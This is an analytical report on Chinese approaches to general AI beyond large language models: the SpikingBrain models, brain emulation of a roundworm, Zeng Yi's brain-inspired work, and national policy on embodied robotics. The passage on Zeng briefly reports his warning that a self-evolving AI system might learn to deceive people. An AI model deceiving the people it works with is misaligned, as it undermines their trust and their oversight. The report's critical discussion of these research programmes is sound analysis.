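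To make up for the detail lost in linear attention, the smaller model, SpikingBrain-7B (seven billion parameters), alternates linear layers with layers that apply exact attention to the last 4,000 or so tokens. The larger model, with 76 billion parameters, uses both methods side by side in most of its layers and keeps full attention in four of 28. Many of its processing blocks also have 16 alternative versions, or "experts", and the model uses only one for each token, so only about 12 billion parameters are active at a time.

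### Spikes by rounding

The spiking part comes afterwards. The team takes the numbers x that flow between the model's layers, sets a threshold according to their average size, and rounds:

V_th = mean(|x|) / k

count = round(x / V_th)

Here k is a setting, normally 3, that controls how many spikes the neurons fire. If four units hold 0.2, −0.1, 0.9 and 0, their average size is 0.3, the threshold is 0.1, and the counts are 2, −1, 9 and 0. The team turns each count into spikes by writing it in binary, with one time step per digit. The count 9 is 1001, so that unit fires at the first and fourth steps. The count 2 takes one spike, the count −1 takes one negative spike, and the unit at 0 does not fire. Four of the 16 time slots hold spikes, and the other 12 need no computation on a suitable chip.

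Pan and colleagues remove the neuron's leak because it makes large models harder to train, and they collapse the time steps into one during training. The result is close to quantisation, the common practice of rounding a model's numbers to save memory and computation. Li's programme promised units with richer internal dynamics, but SpikingBrain's units are simpler than the textbook spiking neuron. Pan and colleagues also compare the table S_t to human memory and, loosely, to the branches through which neurons receive signals, although machine learning researchers had proposed linear attention, which uses such a table, by 2020 for efficiency.

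### Scores against ordinary models

The team started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table compares SpikingBrain-7B, before the spiking step, with Qwen2.5-7B and two other open models of about the same size. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, CMMLU and C-Eval are Chinese counterparts, and HellaSwag tests common sense.

| Test | SpikingBrain-7B | Qwen2.5-7B (parent) | Llama 3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
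|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.8 | 74.2 | 65.7 | 62.6 |
| CMMLU | 71.6 | 81.7 | 52.4 | 44.6 |
| C-Eval | 69.8 | 81.6 | 51.5 | 47.0 |
| HellaSwag | 70.9 | 72.8 | 71.6 | 75.8 |

SpikingBrain-7B matches Llama and Mistral on the English tests and scores far higher on the Chinese ones, but Pan and colleagues note that the other two were trained on little Chinese text. It scores below its parent model on every test in the table, by 8 to 12 points on the three exams. The spiking step lowers scores by about one more point on average across seven tests. After further training to follow instructions, SpikingBrain-7B scored 42.7 on IFEval, which tests this skill, against 73.2 for the corresponding Qwen model.

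The 76-billion-parameter model came closer to its parent, scoring 73.6 on MMLU against 75.3. Pan and colleagues point out that it uses only 12 billion parameters at a time, yet matched or beat ordinary models such as Llama 2, which uses all of its 70 billion and scored 69.6. But the parent, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, beat Llama 2 by more. The team made the larger model's experts by copying the parent's blocks and training them further.

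### Two per cent of what?

SpikingBrain reportedly needed less than 2 per cent of the usual training data. Pan and colleagues trained it on about 150 billion tokens, which is 1.5 per cent of the roughly 10 trillion they say a model typically needs when trained from scratch.

The comparison is misleading, though, because SpikingBrain started from the weights of Qwen2.5, which had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens. Counting those, SpikingBrain has been trained on more data than the ordinary model it came from. The 150 billion tokens were used to convert a finished model to a new kind of attention, and the converted model retains somewhat less knowledge than the original. Pan and colleagues state openly that their method is a conversion, but they still present the 150 billion figure as evidence of data efficiency and make a similar claim about computing power.

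Zhao writes that the SpikingBrain models need not follow the scaling law on which other large models depend. But they can avoid it only because they were developed from an Alibaba model that was built by following it.

### Speed and sparsity

SpikingBrain-7B is much faster than Qwen2.5 on long texts. Given a million tokens and 32 GPUs, it produced its first word after 1.05 seconds, while Qwen2.5 took 27.9 seconds, 26.5 times as long. The better-known figure of "over 100 times" is for four million tokens, where the team could not run Qwen2.5 and estimated its time from a fitted curve. The estimate is reasonable, since the computation needed for full attention grows with the square of the text's length. The advantage shrinks on shorter texts. On a single Chinese GPU, SpikingBrain-7B took 16.0 seconds to read 128,000 tokens and write 128 more, against 38.5 for Qwen2.5, but at 32,000 tokens it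 was slightly slower (8.5 seconds against 8.0).

None of this speed comes from the spikes. Pan and colleagues tested each change separately on a smaller Qwen model. Changing the attention cut the wait for the first word from 12.6 to 4.7 seconds for a 128,000-token input. Adding spikes left the wait unchanged, because on a GPU the model computes with the rounded spike counts and never produces the spikes.

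The spikes are meant to save energy. Pan and colleagues find that 69 per cent of the possible spikes do not occur and that each number takes 1.13 spikes on average. At 0.03 picojoules per addition, this comes to 0.034 picojoules, or 97.7 per cent less than 16-bit arithmetic. Ordinary 8-bit arithmetic would achieve much of that saving, since it uses 85 per cent less energy than 16-bit. The calculation leaves out the energy that an event-driven chip spends on detecting and routing spikes, and it assumes that the chip can skip the stored weights of silent neurons one by one. Memory normally delivers weights in blocks, which Pan and colleagues acknowledge would reduce the saving.

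### Chinese chips, and American ones

Xinhua's *China unveils brain-inspired AI for next-gen efficient computing* (2025) reported that the model was "trained and inferred entirely on home-grown GPU computing". The conversion training did run on Chinese hardware, several hundred C550 processors from MetaX (512, according to Zhao). Zhao adds that the students who did the work had almost no experience with models of this size. They had to adapt much of the software, and training ran for more than two weeks without interruption. The MetaX cluster used 23.4 per cent of its theoretical capacity, against 25.8 per cent for an equivalent cluster of Nvidia A800s. In a separate speed test, a C550 reached between 77 and 93 per cent of the throughput of an Nvidia A100. These are good results for a first attempt with immature software.

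"Entirely" is too strong, however. The team ran the finished models on MetaX chips, but it measured the 26.5-fold speed-up on Nvidia H100s. The result also depended on whatever hardware Alibaba used to train Qwen2.5. SpikingBrain is evidence that Chinese chips can be used to convert and run a large model, which is a smaller job than training one from scratch. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published *SpikingBrain* (2026) in March after review.

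### SpikingBrain 2.0

*SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller successor, made by converting Qwen3-4B into a model with five billion parameters. The conversion used 14 billion tokens, about a tenth of what the first model took. A variant handles images, and the two conversions together needed fewer than 7,000 GPU hours, this time on Nvidia A100s.

The main change was to the model's memory. The first model read long texts quickly but was bad at finding information in them, and it scored 17.2 on RULER, a test of such retrieval, with texts of 32,000 tokens. The new model uses an improved linear attention with several tables, of which each token updates only a few. Nine of its 36 layers use a method developed by other researchers, which divides the earlier text into blocks, picks the most relevant ones and applies exact attention to them. To choose the nine layers,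 the team replaced the original attention in one layer at a time and noted where scores fell most. The RULER score rose to 50.9.

Pan and colleagues compare this score with 62.3 for the basic version of Qwen3-4B. Across eight tests, the new model averages 66.3 and the basic version 69.6. But they had converted the version tuned to follow instructions, which scores 85.6 on RULER and averages 74.1. They note that such tuning helps on tests where a model has to write out its answer, but the tuned version is the fairer measure of what the conversion lost. Further training restored some of the loss. The gap remained widest on hard mathematics. On the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the reasoning version of SpikingBrain 2.0 solved 23 per cent, and 43 per cent after an extra round of learning from a Qwen model. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B solved 73 per cent.

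The speed-up is smaller with more exact attention. At four million tokens, SpikingBrain 2.0 produces its first word 10.1 times as fast as Qwen3-4B, and this time the team measured both models. On eight GPUs, it can also take in ten million tokens, whereas Qwen3-4B runs out of memory at four million. At ten million tokens, SpikingBrain 2.0 takes about an hour and 50 minutes to produce its first word.

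The second paper also gives a more realistic energy estimate than the first. The team designed a circuit for the spiking arithmetic and simulated it in detail alongside an ordinary 8-bit circuit. The spiking circuit took up 71 per cent less area and drew 317 milliwatts against 593, a saving of 46.5 per cent. The first paper had estimated a saving of 85 per cent over 8-bit arithmetic.

Even the lower figure may overstate the design's advantage. Power is energy per second, so the spiking circuit saves energy on a task only if it takes less than about twice as long as the ordinary one. It handles each number as up to seven spikes in sequence, and if that made it take seven times as long, it would use more energy than the ordinary circuit. Pan and colleagues report power and area but not how much work each circuit completes per second. A measurement of energy per token on a physical chip would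 settle this, but neither paper includes one.

### Replacement or economy

The evidence so far suggests that SpikingBrain is a way to make large models more efficient rather than a replacement for them. Both generations take their knowledge from an ordinary large model and lose some of it, but they process very long texts faster and with less memory. A replacement would have to acquire its abilities by some means other than predicting trillions of words, and neither SpikingBrain paper attempts this. The part of the design shown to work, attention that needs less computation, is also used outside brain-inspired research. In the second paper, Pan and colleagues report that many industrial developers now convert their own models in much the same way.

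Li could reply that conversion is only a first step and that his real aim, units with complex dynamics, needs more time. His team has funding for that, having won a place in 2024 on a scheme of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the finance ministry that gives young researchers long-term money for risky basic work. But spiking neurons with a leak and a memory of their own are still hard to train at scale on GPUs, which is why the team simplified its neurons in the first place. In the second paper, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that neuromorphic chips are not yet widely available.

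## Simulating brains and building brain-like minds

SpikingBrain's designers took a finished language model and changed how it computes. Two other Beijing programmes start from the brain. Huang Tiejun of Peking University and BAAI wants to reproduce whole nervous systems on a computer and eventually in hardware. Zeng Yi's laboratory at CASIA uses spiking neurons to build particular mental abilities, such as a sense of one's own body.

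### Copying before understanding

Huang distinguishes his three paths to general AI by where new abilities come from. Large models gain them from data, which he calls "static emergence", according to Hannas and colleagues. Embodied systems gain them by acting on their surroundings, and brain-like systems gain them from complex dynamics, meaning activity that keeps changing over time. According to Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab (2025), Huang describes BAAI's job as "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do". BAAI's work on brain emulation fits this description, since it has no obvious product.

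Huang, Yu and Liu (2019), in *Brain-like Machine*, argue that engineers can build intelligence before they understand it. They say the common assumption that understanding must come first makes an engineering problem depend on solving a harder scientific one. They distinguish the brain's structure (its neurons and connections) from its functions, such as intelligence and consciousness. They propose copying the structure first, training the copy until it performs as expected, and only then studying it to learn how intelligence works. They cite deep learning as a precedent, because its engineers know a network's exact layout but cannot explain why it works so well.

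The plan assumes that scientists can map the brain's structure and that a close enough copy will behave like a brain. Huang and colleagues see no insurmountable technical obstacle to mapping the human brain, which is finite, with about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 connections. In 2019 they expected a detailed map within 20 years. To support the second assumption, they cite a 2009 simulation by Henry Markram's team of a small column of a young rat's cortex, with 10,000 neurons and tens of millions of connections. The simulation produced gamma oscillations, a rhythm found in living brains. Copied structure can therefore produce some brain-like activity, although the simulated column did not perform any task.

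A group at Peking University has also built a chip modelled on the primate retina. A cell in a primate's retina sends at most a few dozen pulses a second on average, while the chip sends up to 40,000, enough to read lettering on a fast-spinning blade. Copying biology worked here, but the engineers already knew what a retina is for and could tell which features to keep, and nobody has a comparable account of the cortex.

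The comparison with deep learning has a similar weakness. Engineers who cannot explain an image classifier can still measure its error on every picture and train it to reduce that error. If a simulated brain behaves oddly, the cause might be a wrong connection, a missing chemical or too simple a model of the neuron, and its builders would need some theory to know where to look. Training could hide such faults, but the more the result depends on training, the less it shows about the copied structure.

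Huang also hopes that brain-like machines might go beyond the limits of ordinary computers. Wolfgang Maass proved that a finite spiking network can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. His network stores a string of binary digits b_1, b_2, … in the time gap φ between two rhythms:

φ = Σ_i b_i · 2^(−i−c)

Here c is a constant that keeps the gap shorter than one cycle. With c = 1, the string 101 becomes 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.3125. In theory, one gap can hold any number of digits. In a physical device, each further digit halves the timing difference the hardware has to detect, and by the twentieth digit the difference is less than a millionth of the unit, so noise would limit how many digits a gap could hold. Huang and colleagues leave open whether such machines could surpass a Turing machine, but accept that brain-like computers built from conventional digital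 parts do not.

### A worm in a simulated world

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of brain model. A simulation reproduces the brain's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary may imitate her style perfectly, but it will probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits. An emulation of her brain would recall the event or report that the memory was missing.

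BAAI published its model of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in 2024. The worm is the natural place to start because the adult hermaphrodite has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, all of them mapped (Liu, Zheng and Wang, 2026, *From small brains to smart machines*). BAAI connected a network of model neurons to a soft body made of 3,341 tetrahedra (small four-sided solids) and moved by 96 muscles. A chemical in the simulated surroundings excites the sensory neurons, and the signal passes through the network to the muscles. The body then bends and moves, which changes the concentration at the worm's head and so the input to the sensory neurons. The model reproduced chemotaxis, the worm's movement towards an attractive chemical.

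The team tuned the network so that the correlations between its neurons' activity approximated those in recordings from real worms, with an error of 0.076. If this is mean squared error, as is usual, the correlation for a pair of neurons is typically off by about 0.28 (√0.076) on a scale from −1 to 1. The network reproduces the overall pattern fairly well, but individual pairs only loosely.

Chemotaxis is only one of the things real worms do. They also learn. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which worms that had spent four hours with a harmful bacterium afterwards avoided its smell. Hunger also changes worms' behaviour, through chemicals called neuromodulators that alter how whole circuits respond. Zanichelli and colleagues note that brain models still largely leave out neuromodulation.

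Even a perfect match in chemotaxis would not prove that the model works like the worm. Two neurons, A and B, may always be active together because A excites B, because B excites A, or because a third neuron excites both. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to silence or stimulate A and see what happens to B. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want tests that disturb the model and the animal in the same way and compare the results. By their definitions, BAAI's worm model aims at emulation because it has neurons, connections and a body, but its chemotaxis alone cannot show that it succeeds.

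The worm's history also counts against the idea that function follows easily from structure. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. OpenWorm, a volunteer project to simulate the entire animal, began in 2011, according to *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025). That paper presents a newer model of the worm's full somatic nervous system, the part outside its feeding organ. Yet Zanichelli and colleagues credit the current models only with reproducing specific behaviours. Huang could correctly reply that a wiring diagram leaves out the strengths of the connections and the chemistry of the cells. But somebody then has to find out which of these details matter, and that requires some of the understanding he hoped to postpone.

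### Zeng Yi's case for brain structure and evolution

In his slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng gives part of his reason for believing that only AI modelled on the brain and its evolution can be truly beneficial. He questions Alan Turing's idea that a machine is as intelligent as a human if it behaves as intelligently, and he worries about machines that seem intelligent but are not. He thinks a mind needs a self, and he traces a path from perceiving oneself to telling oneself from others, then to empathy, and finally to altruism and moral judgment. Like Zhu Songchun, he draws on Wang Yangming, in his case on Wang's teaching that people have an innate knowledge of good and evil.

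Zeng's group builds its models on BrainCog, an open-source software platform for spiking neural networks. In 2022 the team said it would spend the next 20 years or longer building general brain-like AI infrastructure. Most of its published experiments address a single step on his path.

Zeng's team reported in 2023 that its model of bodily self-perception reproduces the rubber hand illusion. In people, the illusion occurs when a person watches a rubber hand being stroked while her own hand, hidden from view, is stroked in time with it. She begins to feel that the rubber hand is hers because the brain combines what it sees with what it feels. The model's mistake is more informative than a correct answer would be, since a system that makes the same mistake as people may be combining the evidence in a similar way. Other models from the group deal with robots recognising themselves in a mirror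 and responding to pain.

Zhao Zhuoya, Zeng and colleagues reported in the journal *Patterns* in 2023 that a spiking model of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think or intend, improves cooperation and competition between several agents. A standard game shows why it might. Two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. A hare is worth 3 to whoever hunts it, while a stag is worth 4 to each hunter if both hunt it and nothing to a hunter who tries alone. If p is the probability that the partner chooses the stag, hunting it is worth 4p on average, which beats the hare only when p is above 0.75. A hunter who can estimate p for each partner will hunt stags with reliable partners and hares with unreliable ones.

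But the hunter gains just as much if an ordinary neural network makes the estimate. Comparing agents with and without theory of mind can therefore show that predicting others is useful. Showing that the brain-like design is useful requires a comparison with a non-spiking agent that also predicts its partners.

The part of Zeng's claim about evolution rests on work that Shen Guobin, Zeng and others published in *PNAS* in 2023. They let the circuits of a spiking network evolve instead of fixing them in advance. Zeng says that evolution produced biologically realistic building blocks, that the evolved networks solved AI problems better, and that their proportions of different neurons match those in real brains. For the last point, he cites biological studies of the balance between excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons, which make them less likely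 to fire. Excitatory neurons outnumber inhibitory ones by roughly four to one in the cortex.

If artificial evolution arrives at the brain's ratio without having it built in, that ratio is probably a good solution to some general problem, such as keeping a network active without letting it run out of control. This is a reason to borrow from the brain, but it doesn't show that only brain-like networks can work, because a search restricted to spiking circuits doesn't test other kinds of network.

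Zeng's doubts about Turing also create a problem for his evidence. A robot that recognises itself in a mirror, or a model that falls for the rubber hand illusion, passes a test of behaviour. If a chatbot's behaviour can mislead, so can theirs. Zeng could answer that his models also copy the mechanism, but he would then need an independent reason to think that these mechanisms, and not others, produce a self. His claim is also about AI that is beneficial as well as intelligent, but he warns that a self-evolving system might learn to deceive people.

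### Learning without backpropagation

Xu Bo and Pu Muming, who publishes in English as Mu-ming Poo, think that learning rules from biology could improve or replace backpropagation. A network with just two connections in a row, w_1 and w_2, shows how backpropagation works:

y = w_2 · w_1 · x

If x = 1, w_1 = 0.5 and w_2 = 2, the output y is 1. If the correct output is 0.6, the error is 0.4. The procedure adjusts w_1 in proportion to the error times w_2 times x, which is 0.4 × 2 × 1 = 0.8, so the correction to the first connection depends on the strength of the second.

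Neuroscientists doubt that the brain learns in this way. According to *Brain-inspired Predictive Coding Improves the Performance of Machine Challenging Tasks*, backpropagation breaks the rule that a connection changes according to the activity around it, and it needs a copy of the network's connection strengths to send the error backwards. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues partly avoided the need for this copy by using fixed random numbers instead. In the example, using 0.7 in place of w_2 gives a correction of 0.28, which is smaller but in the right direction, whereas −0.7 would push w_1 the wrong way. Another team found that these signs matter, and that networks whose substitute numbers had the same signs as the real strengths learned as well as with backpropagation or better. Whether the brain does something similar is still an open question, according to *Theories of Error Back-Propagation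 in the Brain*.

Pu helped to discover one of the brain's own rules. In 1998 he and Bi Guoqiang described how the timing of spikes changes a connection. When the sending neuron repeatedly fires just before the receiving one, the connection grows stronger, and when the order is reversed it grows weaker. A common mathematical version is

Δw = A · e^(−Δt/τ) if the sender fires first

Δw = −A · e^(−Δt/τ) if the receiver fires first

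Here Δt is the time between the two spikes, A is the largest possible change and τ sets how quickly the effect fades. With invented values of A = 0.01 and τ = 20 milliseconds, a sender that fires 10 milliseconds before the receiver strengthens the connection by about 0.006. The rule uses only information available at the connection, and none of it concerns whether the network's answer was right.

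In *Large language models and brain-inspired general intelligence*, Xu and Poo (2023) therefore suggest combining such rules with others that act across the whole network. For instance, neuromodulators can change how readily many connections adapt at once, and other rules determine how long a change lasts. They also suggest merging these rules with the core principle of backpropagation. A main motive is to save energy, since the brain runs on about 20 watts.

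The article is a short position statement with no experiment. Xu and Poo are also more favourable to large models than their inclusion in a survey of critics suggests. They write that LLMs "point to a feasible approach for developing AGI" and want new learning rules partly to make LLMs cheaper and more flexible. Xu's group has worked on one of the problems involved, catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. But Xu's institute still trained its SpikingBrain model by backpropagation. A biological rule that trained a language model of similar size to a similar standard would be much stronger evidence for their position, but none has yet done so.

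### From 302 neurons to 86 billion

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 285 million times as many as the worm, and roughly 14 billion times as many connections. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first map of the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace.

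Huang and colleagues cited a 2016 workshop whose participants hoped to finish mapping the brains of the fruit fly, zebrafish, mouse and marmoset monkey within ten years. By late 2025, scientists had complete maps of the adult fly's brain and were correcting those of zebrafish larvae, but they could not yet map a whole mammal brain. Computing power has been less of an obstacle than Huang expected. In 2019 his team calculated that simulating a human brain in real time, even with simplified neurons, would take about 100 of China's Sunway TaihuLight supercomputers. Large clusters of GPUs have since run simplified simulations approaching the scale of a human brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues now see memory and the links between processors as the main hardware limits.

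The greater shortage is of data for the simulations. No method can yet record the individual spikes of more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. Scientists rarely have data on both the wiring and the activity of the same animal's brain, and they cannot reliably infer one from the other. They also disagree about whether a faithful copy must include glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones or individual molecules. Pu Muming (2019) wrote in *脑科学研究的三大发展方向* that scientists understand well how single nerve cells process information but know little about the network of the whole brain.

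A faithful emulation of a worm would be a major advance for neuroscience but would have only a worm's abilities, so Huang's approach may yield little general intelligence until it can emulate much larger brains. Zeng's models already reproduce human abilities, but only in small, separate pieces, and combining models of pain, the body and other minds does not by itself produce a single mind that can use them all.

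Liu and colleagues advise engineers to extract the principles by which the worm's nervous system works, such as sparse wiring and learning at individual connections, rather than copy it neuron by neuron. They report that combining the worm's 302 neurons into 122 groups, with about 2,400 connections, preserves the network's key properties. If that also holds for larger brains, engineers could leave out much of the biological detail, but they would first have to know which neurons do the same job. In the worm, that took a nearly complete map of the nervous system and detailed knowledge of its cells.

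## Embodiment as a condition for general intelligence

BAAI gave its simulated worm a body because the network had to sense the results of its own movements. Many Chinese AI scientists think general intelligence requires a body for the same reason. Lu Cewu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang He of Peking University defined embodied AI (具身智能) in 2023 as a system that perceives and acts through a physical body and becomes intelligent by interacting with its surroundings. Robots, drones and self-driving cars can qualify, but a factory arm that repeats one programmed movement does not.

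The idea that general intelligence requires embodiment has far more official and commercial support in China than value-driven agents or brain emulation, partly because it could lead to useful robots. It is also the easiest of the three to combine with large language models, so it is doubtful whether it counts as rejecting them.

### Meaning, causes and static data

The argument for embodiment starts with how words get their meaning. A language model learns the word "heavy" from the words around it, while a child learns it partly by trying to lift things. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua already thought that machines would need to interact with the world to acquire concepts such as eating. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a second CSET brief, reports that he has since gone further, arguing in a June 2025 article that human intelligence depends on learning and deciding in a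 physical environment as well as on thinking. The neuroscientist Pu Muming calls an LLM "a piece of software" that can truly interact with its environment only as part of a physical system.

But people can learn much of what a word means without the matching experience. People born blind learn from how others talk that scarlet is closer to orange than to green. They can still connect other words to their remaining senses, though, and a model trained only on text has no senses.

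The next step concerns causal reasoning, which Zhu Songchun finds missing in LLMs. An invented example shows why acting matters. A kettle has a light that glows whenever the water is heating, and somebody switches the kettle on half the time. An observer who never touches it finds

P(heating | light on) = 1 and P(heating | light off) = 0

These figures would look the same if the light heated the water. To find out, the observer can wire the bulb to a battery and control it separately. In the usual notation, "do" marks something the experimenter brings about:

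P(heating | do(light on)) = P(heating | do(light off)) = 0.5

The light makes no difference, so something else, the switch, must control both.

Still, people have done many such experiments and written about them, so a model trained on posts from a repair forum may have learned that a kettle with a dead bulb still boils. A model that learns only from static data is at the greatest disadvantage where nobody has tried or described the experiment. A program can also intervene without a body, by running code and examining the errors. The kettle example is therefore a good argument for letting an AI system act, but a weaker one for giving it a body.

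Lu and Wang contrast "Internet AI", trained on a fixed collection of data, with AI centred on an agent's interaction with its environment. They regard large models' lack of physical interaction as a bottleneck on the way to AGI. Zheng Nanning and colleagues (2025), in *具身智能发展趋势与展望*, similarly expect embodied systems to overcome the limits of models trained on static data by continuing to learn as they perceive, decide and act. Robots can collect information that nobody has written down, such as how hard to grip a ripe tomato, but this does not establish that general intelligence requires such knowledge.

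### Necessary, or only useful?

Some of these scientists claim that AGI is impossible without a body. Andrew Yao said in 2023 that AGI will need embodied entities that interact with the physical world. Wang Yequan of BAAI and Sun Aixin of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore wrote in 2025 that embodied AI is widely seen as either an essential pathway to AGI or part of its definition. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has called embodied intelligence the only way for AI to develop sustainably.

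Others claim only that a body helps. Zheng and colleagues call embodiment "one of the key paths". Huang Tiejun also backs brain emulation as a possible route to AGI, so he presumably does not regard robots as indispensable. Pu expects an LLM to serve as the brain of a robot.

Yao expects large models to remain the foundation, so even the strong claim does not imply that LLMs are a dead end. But he rejects the idea that a model can reach general intelligence by growing larger without acting in the world.

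How much the claim that general intelligence requires a body rules out depends on what counts as a body. Hannas and colleagues note that Chinese researchers use "embodiment" for virtual as well as physical systems. Tongtong, for instance, operates in a simulated town, which *全球首个通用智能人"通通"3.0版亮相* (何, 2026) describes as a training ground. If a simulated body is enough, it is hard to see why a language model that operates a computer by viewing the screen and clicking should not count too. The strong claim would then rule out only systems that never act, and few developers still propose to stop at such systems. If a physical body is required, the claim is more substantial, but neither Tongtong nor ChatGPT meets the condition.

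Human cases do not settle whether general intelligence requires embodiment. Some people who have been almost completely paralysed from birth think and reason normally, so intelligence does not require a skilful body. But these people do have senses, and a brain that evolved to control a body. An advocate of embodiment can argue that their ancestors' interaction with the world shaped their brains through evolution. This argument has the same weakness as Zhu's reply about small data, because defenders of LLMs can similarly argue that training text passes on what people learned by interacting with the world.

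### CSET's Chinese path to AGI

Hannas and colleagues describe embodiment as a route to AGI that China is pursuing nationwide while American companies concentrate on LLMs. Their December 2025 brief combines a timeline of policies, statements by scientists, a survey of research centres and a count of papers. They conclude that China is on course to enrich its economy and achieve a kind of AGI closer to "the totality of human expression".

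There is strong evidence that Chinese researchers are interested in embodied AI. The number of embodied AI papers has risen since 2023 and jumped in the second quarter of 2025. Tsinghua published the most between January 2022 and September 2025, with 43, followed by Peking University with 26. Nine of the twelve most productive institutions are in Beijing or Shanghai. Tsinghua alumni have helped found 18 embodied AI companies, and eight universities plan to offer a degree in the subject. At the second China Embodied AI Conference, in March 2025, the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence issued a white paper naming 15 research areas, from navigation to "embodied consciousness and emotion".

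These counts are smaller than the talk of a national movement suggests. The twelve institutions published at most 199 papers in almost four years, and fewer if any paper is counted under more than one institution. Most of the institutions listed are universities. China Unicom, a state telecoms operator, is the only company among the top 25, so the list gives little information about the firms that make robots. More importantly, the counts don't separate researchers who want robots for practical tasks, such as folding laundry, from those who think robots will lead to AGI.

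The statements address AGI more directly, but Hannas and colleagues describe them as a sample and do not compare them with the views of Chinese scientists who expect less from robots. Some support the conclusion better than others. Zhang Yaqin's is about combining large models with physical laws and knowledge graphs and does not mention a body. Participants at the 2025 conference called embodied intelligence "an important technical path" to AGI, which allows for other paths. Hannas and colleagues concede that embodiment does not lead to AGI automatically, and that it is unclear how far this research will speed up AGI rather than produce better robots.

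They classify Wuhan's large social simulator, Zhu's model of a city district populated by artificial agents, as an extreme case of embodiment. They call Wuhan the starting point of an effort to build a nationwide simulator that would "optimize" most aspects of human interaction. BIGAI's brochure for the World Robot Conference describes the simulator as the second level of general AI, after the individual agent. BIGAI sets out a scale of N = 10^n agents, in which up to a thousand would model a company, tens or hundreds of thousands a community, millions a large city, and 10^8 to 10^10 a civilisation, with the upper end exceeding the number of people alive.

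Wuhan's simulator is already on the scale of a city, but its agents do not appear to be embodied. The argument about meaning concerned an agent that learns what "heavy" means by lifting things, whereas the simulated residents are built from anonymised data and do not lift anything. They do interact with one another, and the simulator may prove useful for planning, but it does not support the idea that intelligence grows out of perception and movement.

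### What the state is paying for

In April 2024, Beijing's Haidian district, home to Tsinghua and Peking University, published one of the earliest plans devoted to embodied AI. The plan covers 2024 to 2026 and defines embodiment as the ability of a system or machine to interact in real time with its physical or virtual environment. Haidian meant the plan as a platform for the whole country's development. The district opened an industrial park for embodied AI in February 2025, and Hannas and colleagues count 297 embodied AI companies now in the district.

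The central government followed on 5 March 2025, when Premier Li Qiang's annual work report mentioned embodied AI for the first time. About ten provinces and cities mentioned embodied AI or intelligent robots in their own reports.

*Embodied AI* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, lists five things Beijing hopes to gain from embodied AI, in this order: economic growth, help with an ageing population, military strength, an export industry on which other countries depend, and AGI. Its evidence for the AGI goal comes mostly from the state think tank CAICT and scholars such as Zhang Bo. The work report itself lists embodied AI as an industry of the future, alongside biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G.

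*Embodied AI*, a report from the Berlin institute MERICS (Chang, Arcesati and Junusova, 2026), puts still less weight on AGI, which it mentions as a benefit that Beijing "possibly" sees. It attributes the push to a shrinking workforce, rising wages and the wish to keep whole industrial supply chains inside China. Beijing's plan for 2025 to 2027 fits this reading, with measurable targets of about 10,000 robots in use and an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion). There are a few exceptions, such as a 2024 guide to grading embodied AI whose top level is AGI. On the whole, though, officials talk about factories rather than the general intelligence that interests the scientists, and the spending does not show that officials accept the scientists' argument.

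The 15th Five-Year Plan makes embodied AI a leading "new industry track". Chang and colleagues report that a national venture fund and three regional ones are to invest 1 trillion yuan over 20 years in robotics and other new technologies. Some local governments pay up to 30 per cent of the cost of automation projects. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer warn that provinces may duplicate one another's work, as they did with electric cars, but add that the electric-car effort, though wasteful, also produced world-leading companies.

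China's robots fall well short of its plans for them. China made about 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, roughly 90 per cent of the world's total, but it makes more than half a million ordinary industrial robots a year. The founder of UBTech, a leading maker, says that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. Chang and colleagues say that videos of robots dancing and kickboxing are misleading because the robots are usually following a program or a human operator. Most of the leading firms also depend on chips and software from the American company Nvidia.

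The weakness of embodied AI most relevant to AGI is its supply of data. Hannas and colleagues say that, in theory, one of its advantages is that its data is limited only by the size and variety of the universe. Chang and colleagues find that in practice robot data is scarce and hard to share, because firms use different hardware and every robot has to record touch and position as well as images. Each hour of data also costs money to collect. AgiBot, a Shanghai company, runs a data "factory" where people operate more than 100 robots.

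### Tong Brain

BIGAI launched Tong Brain (通脑) in April 2025 as an attempt to move from a virtual body to physical ones, and presented it as a major result at a Beijing technology forum in March 2026. Huang Siyuan, who heads BIGAI's robotics centre, told 世界新聞網 that Tong Brain transfers Tongtong's core technology to several types of robot (*中關村論壇閉幕「通通3.0」跨越式升級 發布21項重大科技成果*, 2026).

BIGAI describes Tong Brain as a loop of perception, understanding, decision and execution. The robot uses spatial perception and memory to interpret the scene, its task and the results of its last action. It then reasons about what to do and chooses according to its values. Finally, it passes the choice to "policies", learned rules that turn camera images into movements. The robot then perceives the new scene, and the loop starts again.

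A small invented example shows what the memory adds. A robot stands at point (3, 1) in a flat, measured in metres, and sees a cup 2 metres to the east. It stores the cup at (5, 1). Later it is at (3, 4), facing north, and somebody asks for the cup, which is out of view. The robot subtracts its own position from the stored one:

(5, 1) − (3, 4) = (2, −3)

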